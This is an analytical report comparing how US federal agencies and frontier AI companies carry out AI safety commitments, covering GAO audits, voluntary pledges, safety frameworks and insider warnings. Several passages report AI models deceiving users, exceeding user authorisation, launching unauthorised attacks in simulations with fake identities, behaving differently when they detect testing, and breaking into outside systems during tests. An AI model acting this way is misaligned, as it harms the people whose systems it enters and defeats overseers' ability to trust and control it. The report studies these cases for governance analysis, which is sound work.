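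### The Pentagon's unfinished tasks

By April 2026, nearly four years after publishing its 64 lines of effort, the Pentagon had completed 35 of them, according to Military Times (2026). This count probably overstates the department's progress, because it gives naming a lead for responsible AI the same weight as building a tool that tests whether a system is reliable.

GAO also surveyed officials on 10 AI projects, out of 378 uses that the department had reported by February 2026. The projects include systems that identify targets and process surveillance. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's six tenets for responsible AI, and six officials had identified risks in using their system in the field. But four of the 10 said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, as KJZZ reports, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor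 the system in use, which is a serious gap at any stage of a project. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so a few of these answers may improve, and 10 projects are too few to represent all 378 uses.

The council where the department's components discuss such problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. During the gap, four components had difficulties that they thought more collaboration could have eased. The Responsible AI Division, which organises the council, had seven empty posts. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill them while their office was being restructured.

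The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage. It had done neither by October 22, but the report had come out only eight days earlier, so it is too early to fault the department.

### How far to trust agencies' reports about themselves

Much of this record rests on what agencies report about their own work. In October 2026 GAO published a check on the reliability of such reports, though it covered large technology projects in general, not AI in particular. Chief information officers rate the risk of their agencies' major projects on a public website. GAO used the agencies' internal risk documents to make its own ratings of 53 projects, each with at least $35 million of development work.

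ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that GAO's and the agencies' risk ratings matched for 27 projects. GAO rated the risk higher than the agency did for 24 projects and lower for two. The 24 included Login.gov, the service people use to sign in to many government websites.

The direction of these disagreements matters more than their number, because the agency was more optimistic than GAO in 24 of the 26. If agencies made only random mistakes, both directions would be equally likely, and the chance of at least 24 optimistic ratings would be about 1 in 190,000. That figure treats the projects as independent, which is not quite right, because ratings within an agency are made using the same method and under the same boss. It also assumes that GAO isn't systematically too pessimistic. Even so, some bias toward optimism in the agencies' ratings seems very likely.

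The bias could arise without dishonesty, because agencies had failed to update 21 of the 53 ratings on time, and a project that has run into trouble since its last rating will look safer than it is. Commerce and Defense rejected GAO's recommendations and defended their methods. The remaining evidence may also become harder to find, since OMB plans to close the website and has given no date for its replacement.

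Errors in AI inventories have looked more like confusion than concealment, at least in the past. GAO reviewed 20 agencies' inventories in 2023 and found only five with complete information on every use. According to FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are ‘not fully comprehensive and accurate,’ GAO reports*, nine agencies had included research projects they were supposed to omit, and two had listed technology that wasn't AI. An agency trying to hide things would not make those mistakes. But the stakes were lower then, because listing a system did not yet oblige an agency to test it or switch it off. Now that it does, agencies have a reason to understate risk, so their claims that a system is safe or isn't high-impact deserve skepticism.

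### Why testing and records lag

The simplest explanation is a shortage of people. The IRS research unit that produces the AI inventory, and whose managers gave documentation a low priority, lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. Three of its directors who were heavily involved in AI resigned in May 2025. Elsewhere in the agency, a central AI team lost half its staff and paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 projects, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says* (2026). Cuts can also undermine safeguards. Human oversight is one of the seven practices, but an Agriculture Department official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

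Staffing affects whether agencies carry out their duties, but it is partly a choice. The IRS planned to use more AI while it was losing staff who understood AI. The Pentagon asked for $435 million for its central AI office in 2025, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain the seven empty posts in the division for responsible AI. Recording a data check that a team has already done also takes much less time than doing the check.

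The seniority of the official responsible explains less than one might expect. Large agencies follow the same rule on how senior a Chief AI Officer must be, yet their results range from 90 completed entries at Veterans Affairs to nothing from Justice. The Pentagon's council stopped meeting while the AI chief still reported to the Deputy Secretary, and resumed in August 2025, the month the post moved down a level. The move may still have done harm, since officials blamed the restructuring for the vacancies. Wang and colleagues also raise a reasonable concern that an officer with two jobs will neglect the newer one.

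Changed priorities are a stronger explanation at the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January 2026 that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ. An official who hears that has little reason to delay a project to finish a monitoring plan. New priorities also disrupted the SBA. By March 2025, all 21 AI uses on its internal list had been paused, retired or never launched, partly so the agency could check them against new executive orders. But changed priorities are only part of the explanation. The incomplete inventories of 2023 and the start of the council's long break date from the Biden years, and Labor and Veterans Affairs reported full compliance under President Trump.

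The lack of penalties, the remaining explanation, can't by itself account for why agencies carry out some duties and neglect others. No official is known to have lost a bonus or a post over the April deadline, but nobody faced a penalty for failing to publish a compliance plan either, and nearly every large agency published one in 2024.

The difference probably depends on how much work a duty takes and who would notice if an agency skipped it. A few people can write a plan in a few weeks, and any reporter can see that it is missing, which would embarrass the agency. A proper test can take months, and hardly anyone outside the agency can tell whether it happened, so skipping it carries little risk of embarrassment. An agency that is short of staff and whose leaders want speed will naturally save time on work that outsiders are unlikely to notice.

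If this is right, named owners and deadlines are useful but not enough, and the administrative view has to be combined with independent checks. The IRS had a detailed policy, an official responsible for each system and a fixed date. Yet four of five systems had no records of data testing, and the public learned this only because an inspector general asked to see the records.

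## Do AI companies carry out the commitments they make?

AI companies have no inspector general who can demand their records, so most of the evidence on whether they keep their promises comes from documents they chose to publish and employees who chose to talk. This evidence suggests that companies usually keep promises to publish something or run some kind of test, but are much less likely to keep promises that tie up resources for years. They do sometimes hold back a product at a real cost.

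### Sixteen companies and eight promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight promises to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models by attacking them, share information about dangers, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. The promises didn't specify how much of each was enough.

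*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored companies by splitting the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. One question was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team. To get a yes, the company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors. That is low agreement for yes-or-no questions, which the paper attributes largely to the vague wording of the promises.

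OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with four (13%). The average was 53% (54% in the paper's abstract). The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. The early signers may already have been doing this kind of work, so the study can't show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour.

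The average also combines scores that mean different things. Companies scored 92% for marking AI-made audio and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and got their points for having nothing to mark. They scored 17% for protecting model weights. Three questions determined that score: whether the company described its security for the weights, had a programme to detect insiders who might steal them, and limited access to staff who needed it. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two out of three.

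A zero here is weak evidence of bad security. Describing defences in detail helps attackers, and only one of the eight promises was to report anything to the public. Some of the 11 companies also had few weights to protect, because they mostly built products on other companies' models, and Meta gave away the weights of its main models. Still, five companies described at least some of their security without obvious harm, so the others could probably have disclosed more. Outsiders don't know how well those 11 companies protect their weights.

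A full score can be just as misleading, because yes-or-no scoring gives the same credit for one week of testing as for six. OpenAI got every point for testing its models, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed the internal tests of GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, into a single week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

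The promise to offer bounties for reporting flaws had a similar problem. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer it was so vague that a company could exclude many flaws in the models themselves from its bounty programme and still arguably comply. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded tricks for getting a model to help with misuse, which are among the flaws that matter most for safety.

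### What the safety frameworks promise

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. Twelve have done so, but six others that made the promise, including the French company Mistral, had not when researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Outsiders can rarely check a promise completely, but they can check this one by looking for a framework on each company's website.

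The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, covering how the company finds risks, decides which are acceptable and reduces them, and who is in charge. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

These scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to work out their methods. But AI companies could score much higher using practices their competitors already follow. The paper calculates that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice among its competitors on each criterion. On governance alone it would score 75%, against a median of 20%, the widest gap in any of the four areas. Governance practices such as appointing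 a risk officer are long established, unlike methods for proving that a very capable model is safe, which nobody has yet worked out.

Most companies did describe how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, and 10 of the 12 scored at least 50% for it. They were much weaker on who could challenge that decision:

- Eight companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. Only Anthropic described such a post in any detail.
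- Only G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, had a management committee dedicated to risk. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, so its scores deserve some caution.
- Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero on internal audit.
- All 12 scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

The six-part test includes a success criterion, but no framework stated a measurable one for safeguards against misuse, such as the maximum share of attacks that may get through.

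Companies don't always keep the commitments in their frameworks. xAI committed in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. Grok 4 also exceeded the limits on hacking ability in a draft of xAI's framework. The final version, published in August 2025, a month after the model's release, omitted those limits.

Counting broken promises makes companies look more reliable than they are, because a company that deletes a limit before anyone can hold it to that limit has not technically broken a promise. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models become too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system began to erode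 before governments had anything durable to replace it.

For the index, published in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute organised an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, so one might expect its index to be strict, but its ranking is close to the others:

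| Company | White House promises (to the end of 2024) | Safety framework (2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

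All three ratings depend mainly on what companies publish, so their agreement is limited evidence of what companies actually do. A company can score well on each by writing thorough documents, even if it doesn't follow them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also surveyed the companies, but only five of the nine answered.

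### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced its superalignment team, which would research how to control AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, would lead the team, and over the next four years it would get 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date". Experiments on large models require many chips, so keeping this promise would leave fewer for product teams.

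Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its share of computing power had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

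That summer OpenAI told US senators that the 20% was always meant for safety work across the whole company. That is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, in which OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models. If work on ChatGPT's filters counts towards the 20%, OpenAI may have met the target without giving the team anything.

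| Part | OpenAI's 2023 pledge |
|---|---|
| Owner | Two named leaders for the research, but nobody answerable for supplying the chips |
| Action | Clear: give computing power to research on controlling much smarter AI |
| Deadline | July 2027, with no amounts due before then |
| Success criterion | A precise percentage with no stated method of calculation |
| Evidence | None promised |
| Consequence | None stated |

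The pledged percentage can be read in at least three ways, though it made the pledge look unusually easy to check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. On the first reading, the team would get 20,000 of them for all four years. On the second, it would get a fifth of one year's use, spread over the four years, which comes to 5,000 chips at a time. On the third, which is the version OpenAI gave the senators, safety work would get a fifth of whatever the company has. If the company grew to a million chips, that would be 200,000, or 40 times as many as on the second reading. No published definition rules out any of these readings.

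The biggest problem was probably that no one was responsible for providing the chips. Sutskever and Leike needed them but had to ask, and whoever refused had made no promise to provide them. The long deadline made this worse, because even in December 2026 OpenAI could still argue that it had seven months left.

A better version of the commitment would have made the executive who allocates chips responsible for giving the team a stated amount each quarter, and required that the figures go to a board committee. The committee would then have seen any shortfall by the end of 2023, while the team still existed. The testimony makes it very likely that the team didn't get what OpenAI promised it. But OpenAI has never published the figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the team got or whether the company has since met the looser version of the commitment.

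### The model that OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI's record looks considerably better in late summer 2026. In August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model under its framework, and it limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

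On September 28, OpenAI went further and shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and telling them accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it also gave up less easily on hard tasks. The two results may be connected, since a model that keeps trying when it gets stuck has more chances to do something it shouldn't.

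Scrapping Astra 6.1 had downsides for OpenAI. The decision came a day before the company's conference for software developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026). Jackson also points out that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models, which is a reason to doubt that the decision was a publicity stunt. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, fairly quickly, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

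Jain explained OpenAI's decision, but the company hasn't made clear who made it. It matters a good deal whether the board's safety committee stopped a launch that the chief executive wanted, or the chief executive stopped it without being asked.

OpenAI named the qualities it tested but published no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether it set one before seeing the results. The pass mark may also be lower than it sounds. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models. For example, it invented fake identities to deceive software developers. The institute noted that the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

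This standard held where the computing pledge had not, probably in part because the two were designed differently. A model stays unreleased unless someone approves its launch, so a safety team with bad test results only has to prevent approval. Sutskever and Leike repeatedly had to win arguments for more chips against teams with products to ship. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure would also have been visible to millions of users within days of release, whereas people outside the company can't see whether a team received its chips.

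Outside pressure probably helped too. By late September, OpenAI had disclosed several cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems. California's SB 53 had been in force for nine months, and the state sued OpenAI seven weeks later. No law required OpenAI to shelve the model, but its managers had good reason to worry about how a court would judge another incident. The case shows that a company can stop a launch voluntarily, but it is weaker evidence that a company would do so without outside pressure.

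### What the insiders say

Employees know things about their companies that the ratings don't capture, and an unusual number of them spoke up in autumn 2026. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with lives", according to Fortune (2026), and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

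Coxon had less to gain from exaggerating than most insiders do. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, although he still held shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, which isn't long to learn how a company handles its promises.

Two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Samuel Marks, another research lead, said commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors keep companies building. He said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Fortune,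 2026).

These statements are mostly about how dangerous AI is. None of the three identified a test that Anthropic had promised and skipped. But Marks's remark means that a company could carry out every procedure in its framework and still be unable to keep a promise that its models will be safe.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI bears more directly on whether the company does what it says, because he led the writing of its safety reports. He called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. His criticism and OpenAI's reply could both be true. A judgment about a whole culture is also hard for outsiders to use, because it doesn't identify which duty somebody failed to carry out.

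On November 24, Axios reported on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. It said many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some thought the problem was fixable and others wanted training to stop. Some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* notes that the employees are unnamed. People who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues, and interviews with about two dozen people can't establish what share of the staff holds these views.

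OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The companies' recent delays make both replies fairly credible. But Anthropic also conceded one of the critics' best points, that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Withholding a model keeps users from harming the public with it, but offers much less protection against a model that escapes from a test or sabotages the company's own research.

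Anthropic disclosed in August that its staff were heavily using an unreleased system called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The break-ins that both companies admitted to over the summer began in their own test environments, so a check that applies only at launch would have prevented none of them. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before staff use it widely.

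### How far public evidence reaches

Without legal compulsion, the leading companies have published frameworks, tested their models, let some outsiders examine them and occasionally given up a launch. These actions are too substantial to dismiss as public relations, and they are evidence against the strongest version of the legal view. But the same companies have weakened their pledges to pause, and OpenAI apparently withheld resources from the team it had promised to supply. Companies with less advanced models have often done very little.

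Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to follow their own frameworks. When a company keeps a promise this year, it may therefore be impossible to tell whether it does so out of conviction or to comply with the law.

Several of the remaining doubts are about ordinary facts that somebody inside the company could look up in an afternoon:

| Question | What outsiders have | What would settle it |
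|---|---|---|
| Can a thief get at the model weights? | General descriptions from a few companies | Access logs and the results of staged thefts |
| Did OpenAI's safety researchers get their computing power? | Former employees' accounts and OpenAI's later reading of the pledge | Monthly chip use by team since July 2023 |
| Did GPT-6.1 Astra fail a standard that OpenAI had set beforehand? | Jain's explanation and press reports | The dated pass mark, the test results and a record of who decided |
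| Do warnings from staff change decisions? | Resignations and unnamed sources | Internal safety reports matched with what managers did next |

An auditor could read most of these records without publishing anything that would help a thief or a competitor. The auditors due under the White House Accord might ask for some of them, but the Accord doesn't require companies to hand them over.

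## How agencies and companies differ, and whether the same tools work in both

Agencies and companies both readily publish plans and run some kind of test, but they do much less well at work that takes months and that outsiders can't see. If they fall short for the same reasons, each could borrow the other's tools; otherwise, a tool that binds the tax agency might achieve nothing at OpenAI.

| | Federal agency | Frontier AI company |
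|---|---|---|
| Who can impose a duty | Congress, the President through OMB, and the agency's head | The chief executive and the board, plus a few duties from state and European law |
| Who owns it | The Chief AI Officer, and the official who accepts each system's risk | Whoever the company chooses, though the chief executive usually decides on launches |
| How staff gain or lose | Legal pay scales, modest awards, and a right for most career staff to appeal a dismissal | Shares and bonuses with no legal limit, and dismissal at will for most US staff |
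| Who controls the money | Congress, then the agency's head | The chief executive and the board, who need investors' support |
| What it must publish | Compliance plans, AI inventories and summaries of waivers | A safety framework, and a risk summary with each new model |
| Who checks | An inspector general and GAO | Internal teams, a board committee and evaluators the company hires |
| How the duty ends | OMB replaces its memo, or Congress changes the law | The company amends its policy |

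Agencies and companies differ most in pay. A federal executive earning $200,000 can receive an award of at most $40,000 in a year. An AI researcher who holds $5 million in company shares gains or loses $50,000 whenever the share price moves 1%. Companies can therefore offer much larger rewards for safety, but their staff also have much more to gain from a fast launch.

Job protection at government agencies makes it harder to remove a manager who neglects a test, but also harder to remove a tester who reports a bad result. A tester at an AI company has to rely mainly on whistleblower laws, which cover fewer situations.

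Companies can also move money and people faster than agencies can. An agency starts preparing its budget about 18 months before the spending begins, and OMB gave Chief AI Officers only an advisory role on AI investments. Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety projects in November 2026 alone.

The official responsible for the commitment at an agency also has a more conflicted job. A fact sheet on M-25-21, quoted by MeriTalk, recasts Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates", but they also decide on waivers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a narrower job. Anthropic says it includes approving development and launch decisions and checking major contracts against the policy. The officer shares the most important decisions with the chief executive.

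Outside checks are much stronger in government, where GAO can examine even the people who write the rules. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that GAO compared OMB's guidance with ten privacy challenges and found that the guidance fully addressed only two. Anyone can criticise OpenAI's published framework, but no outsider has a comparable ongoing right to see how the company applies it. Government is not always open either, and *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a White House process with AI companies that kept many details confidential.

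### What research on the two sectors has found

Many people think of agencies as having vague goals, many rules and managers with little freedom, and of companies as the opposite. In James Q. Wilson's well-known account, *Bureaucracy* (1989), an agency generally can't keep money it saves, can't hire or buy as its managers would like, and must pursue goals that other people chose. Its managers therefore tend to worry more about breaking rules than about failing to get results.

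Boyne (2002), in *Public and Private Management*, checked 13 supposed differences between public and private organisations against 34 studies and found mostly supportive evidence for only three. Public organisations were more bureaucratic, and their managers cared less about money and felt less committed to their organisation. Even these findings are shaky, because most of the studies didn't rule out other explanations.

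Whether goals are vaguer in government than in business remains an open question. In surveys from the 1980s and 1990s, government managers generally described their goals as no less clear than business managers did. A later review of 41 studies found evidence of vaguer goals in government, along with less autonomy and stricter accountability.

There is better evidence that agencies have more red tape than companies, especially in hiring, firing and buying. Those rules slow down an agency that needs an AI tester. But officials don't seem to be unusually fond of rules. Barry Bozeman and Hal Rainey found in *Organizational Rules and the "Bureaucratic Personality"* (1998) that business managers were more likely than officials to want more rules.

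Researchers disagree about whether these differences affect results. *Dimensions of publicness and organizational performance* concludes that being public affects an organization's efficiency and equity, but that the size and even the direction of the effect vary between studies. *The End of Publicness?*, a review focused on health care, is more sceptical and concludes that public and private management are alike in all important respects.

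Few studies test whether the same tool works equally well in the public and private sectors. *Impact of Performance Management in Public and Private Organizations* (Ulrik Hvidman and Simon Calmar Andersen, 2014) compared Danish schools and found that performance management was associated with better student results in private schools but not in public ones. Schools are very different from AI companies, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a tool that works in one sector will work in the other.

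"Public" and "private" are also matters of degree. Scott and Falcone's *Comparing public and private organizations* describes a "dimensional" approach, in which an organisation can be more or less public in its ownership, its funding and its subjection to government control. OpenAI, for example, has private owners and investors but is under some government control, because since 2025 it has had to notify California's attorney general before materially changing its safety committee's authority.

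Wilson also observed that some managers can see what their staff do but not what it achieves. In peacetime, for example, army officers can watch soldiers train but can't see whether they would win a war. Such organisations manage by procedure, because that is what managers can observe. Safety work at an AI company is similar, since managers can see the tests but not whether a catastrophe has become less likely.

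### "Test before use" in an agency and a company

Suppose a benefits agency wants a program that flags suspicious claims, and an AI company wants to launch a model that is good at hacking. Each must test its system before use.

The agency's order comes from OMB. Because the program helps decide who qualifies for benefits, OMB presumes it is high-impact, so the agency must test the program, have someone outside the project review the impact assessment, and get an official to accept the risk in writing.

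The company's order comes from its own framework, which California law requires it to follow. Staff first test whether the model has reached a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while a "Critical" one also needs them during development. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is "Critical" for hacking if it could find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI's advisory group recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders accept or reject.

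"Before use" comes much earlier for the company. The benefits program can't hurt a claimant until it handles a real claim, whereas OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has since divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move. OpenAI also now trains its frontier models without live internet access. These changes improve on checking only at launch, but the company commits less firmly on who reviews its decisions, writing that they "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

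Agencies and companies both label their own systems, and the strictest duties depend on that label. An agency's label depends on what the system is used for, while a company's depends on what the model can do. An agency can therefore change the label by changing how it uses the system. If a clerk now reviews every flagged claim, for example, officials can argue that the program is no longer a principal basis for decisions. Human review doesn't reduce a model's ability to hack, so a company has to dispute the test or the threshold instead.

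### What happens when someone wants an exception

Now suppose that testing runs late in both places. The agency has promised its program for June, and the company's main competitor is about to launch. The managers have several ways out:

| Way out | Who decides | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|
| Agency grants a waiver | The Chief AI Officer, in writing | A summary of the waiver and its justification |
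| Agency reclassifies the system | An agency official, whom the Chief AI Officer can overrule | A summary of the reasons, if the use is on OMB's list |
| Agency retires the system | The agency | A changed entry in the inventory |
| Company amends its policy | At Anthropic, the board, after consulting the Trust | The new text and a list of changes |
| Company judges that the model is below the threshold | Usually the company's leaders | Whatever evidence the company publishes |

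Reclassification is a more worrying loophole than retirement, because a system that nobody uses can't hurt anyone. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave the "high impact" label to two of its nearly 450 AI uses, compared with 59% of uses at Veterans Affairs. None of the four uses that HHS put under the Biden administration's equivalent labels in 2024 has the new label.

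One of the four is a Palantir system that processes information about the parents of children separated from their families. The department's reason is that the system only extracts key data points and isn't a principal basis for decisions. That may be right, but if the software misses a parent's details, an official who never sees them can't correct the mistake. Another planned system, which the department didn't even list as presumed high-impact, would make the "first cut at scoring" scholarship essays.

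OPM's August 2026 memo on hiring applies similar reasoning across the government. According to FedScoop, OPM thinks an AI output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. This test is fair if officials do all three, but an official who approves each recommendation after ten seconds could claim the same exemption. Under M-25-21, a system can be high-impact even when a human oversees it.

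Agencies rarely use waivers. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) argues that M-25-21 made waivers easier to get, although the earlier memo's wording was almost the same. She also found that Homeland Security and the General Services Administration hadn't disclosed whether they had any.

Companies usually change the rule instead. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that only prompts more evaluation and preparation, because it had decided that these abilities didn't need those safeguards.

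Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance. Instead, it had to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold, using the best tests available at the time. It had a good reason for the change, because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, but it also removed a pass mark that outsiders could have held the company to. Similarly, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's 2025 framework neither described its capability tests in detail nor specified how the company would respond to a Critical model.

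OpenAI had to fill that gap under pressure. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework after the warning about Astra's hacking abilities in August 2026. This time it tightened its safeguards. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, as saying staff could not proceed with affected work for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. Amending a policy can make it safer, but it is better to decide how to handle a dangerous model before building one.

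Companies could borrow the waiver from agencies. A company that wants to skip one test for one model currently has to break its policy, decide that the policy doesn't apply, or rewrite it for every later model too. Anthropic comes closest to having an alternative because it must report noteworthy deviations from the safeguards in its Risk Reports, but it usually has to do so only afterwards. With a waiver, a named executive could sign a temporary exception before the launch and send it to the board, and the rule would still apply to the next model.

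### Different pressures or the same weaknesses?

One explanation of the failures is that companies and agencies face fundamentally different pressures. Companies cut corners because of competitors and investors, while agencies do so because elections change their priorities and fixed pay gives managers little reason to try harder. The other explanation is that in both settings, the people responsible have too little rank, staff or time, and they report on their own work.

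Organisations in the same setting behave differently, so the setting doesn't determine the result. The Departments of Veterans Affairs and Justice work for the same President under much the same pay rules, yet only one reported on its safeguards after the April deadline. SaferAI scored the best safety framework among competing AI companies more than four times as high as the worst. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite intense competition.

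The mundane explanation, a lack of staff and resources, fits many of the details. OpenAI's superalignment team had to ask other people for chips, and seven of the ten posts in the Pentagon's responsible AI division were empty. Langevin notes that some Chief AI Officers hold the role only in an acting capacity or combine it with unrelated work, and have limited support. Rank seems to matter least, since Veterans Affairs and Justice performed so differently.

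Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon was short of money overall. Their safety teams lacked resources largely because leaders preferred to spend them elsewhere. Competition helps explain that preference in companies, while political change helps explain it in agencies. Anthropic cited its competitors when it gave up its promise to pause, and OMB dropped the duty to notify people about AI decisions after a change of president. The Pentagon's leaders also think they are in a race, however, which makes the contrast less sharp.

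Outside pressures therefore seem to mostly explain why leaders weaken a commitment, while missing staff and self-reporting seem to better explain why units fail to carry out the commitments that remain, such as the IRS's duty to document its tests.

### Which tools transfer

Public inventories should transfer well from agencies to companies. A company could list every frontier model it uses, including unreleased ones, with the date of each model's last safety review and the name of the person who approved its use. The federal experience suggests the first attempts would be poor. FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* reports that early federal inventories were full of inconsistencies and delays. As recently as 2025, NASA's count jumped from 18 uses to 425 mainly because the agency changed what it reported, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use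 increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

A company has far fewer frontier models to count than the government has uses of AI, which number about 3,600. The company would worry more about competitors learning of its unreleased models. It could give regulators the full list and publish only the number of models and how many had passed review, as agencies do for some of the systems they withhold.

Bonuses do not carry over well from companies to agencies. Federal awards are small, and Boyne's evidence suggests that public managers care less about money than private managers do. Targets worked in English public hospitals, but chief executives there risked losing their jobs if they missed them. An agency would probably do better to make a good performance rating depend on passing an independent test. Microsoft's experience with security suggests that bonuses are not a proven tool for AI safety in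 companies either.

Internal audit can work in both agencies and companies, but its independence is harder to secure in a company. The law generally stops an agency's head from blocking an inspector general's audit. A company's board can promise its auditors the same freedom, but it can also withdraw the promise. Withdrawing it would be harder if the promise were in a contract that neither side can end alone, like OpenAI's memorandum with California. Inspectors general often arrive after a system is running, as they did at the IRS. Agencies could learn from OpenAI's reviews at each stage, which come earlier, when changing course is easier.

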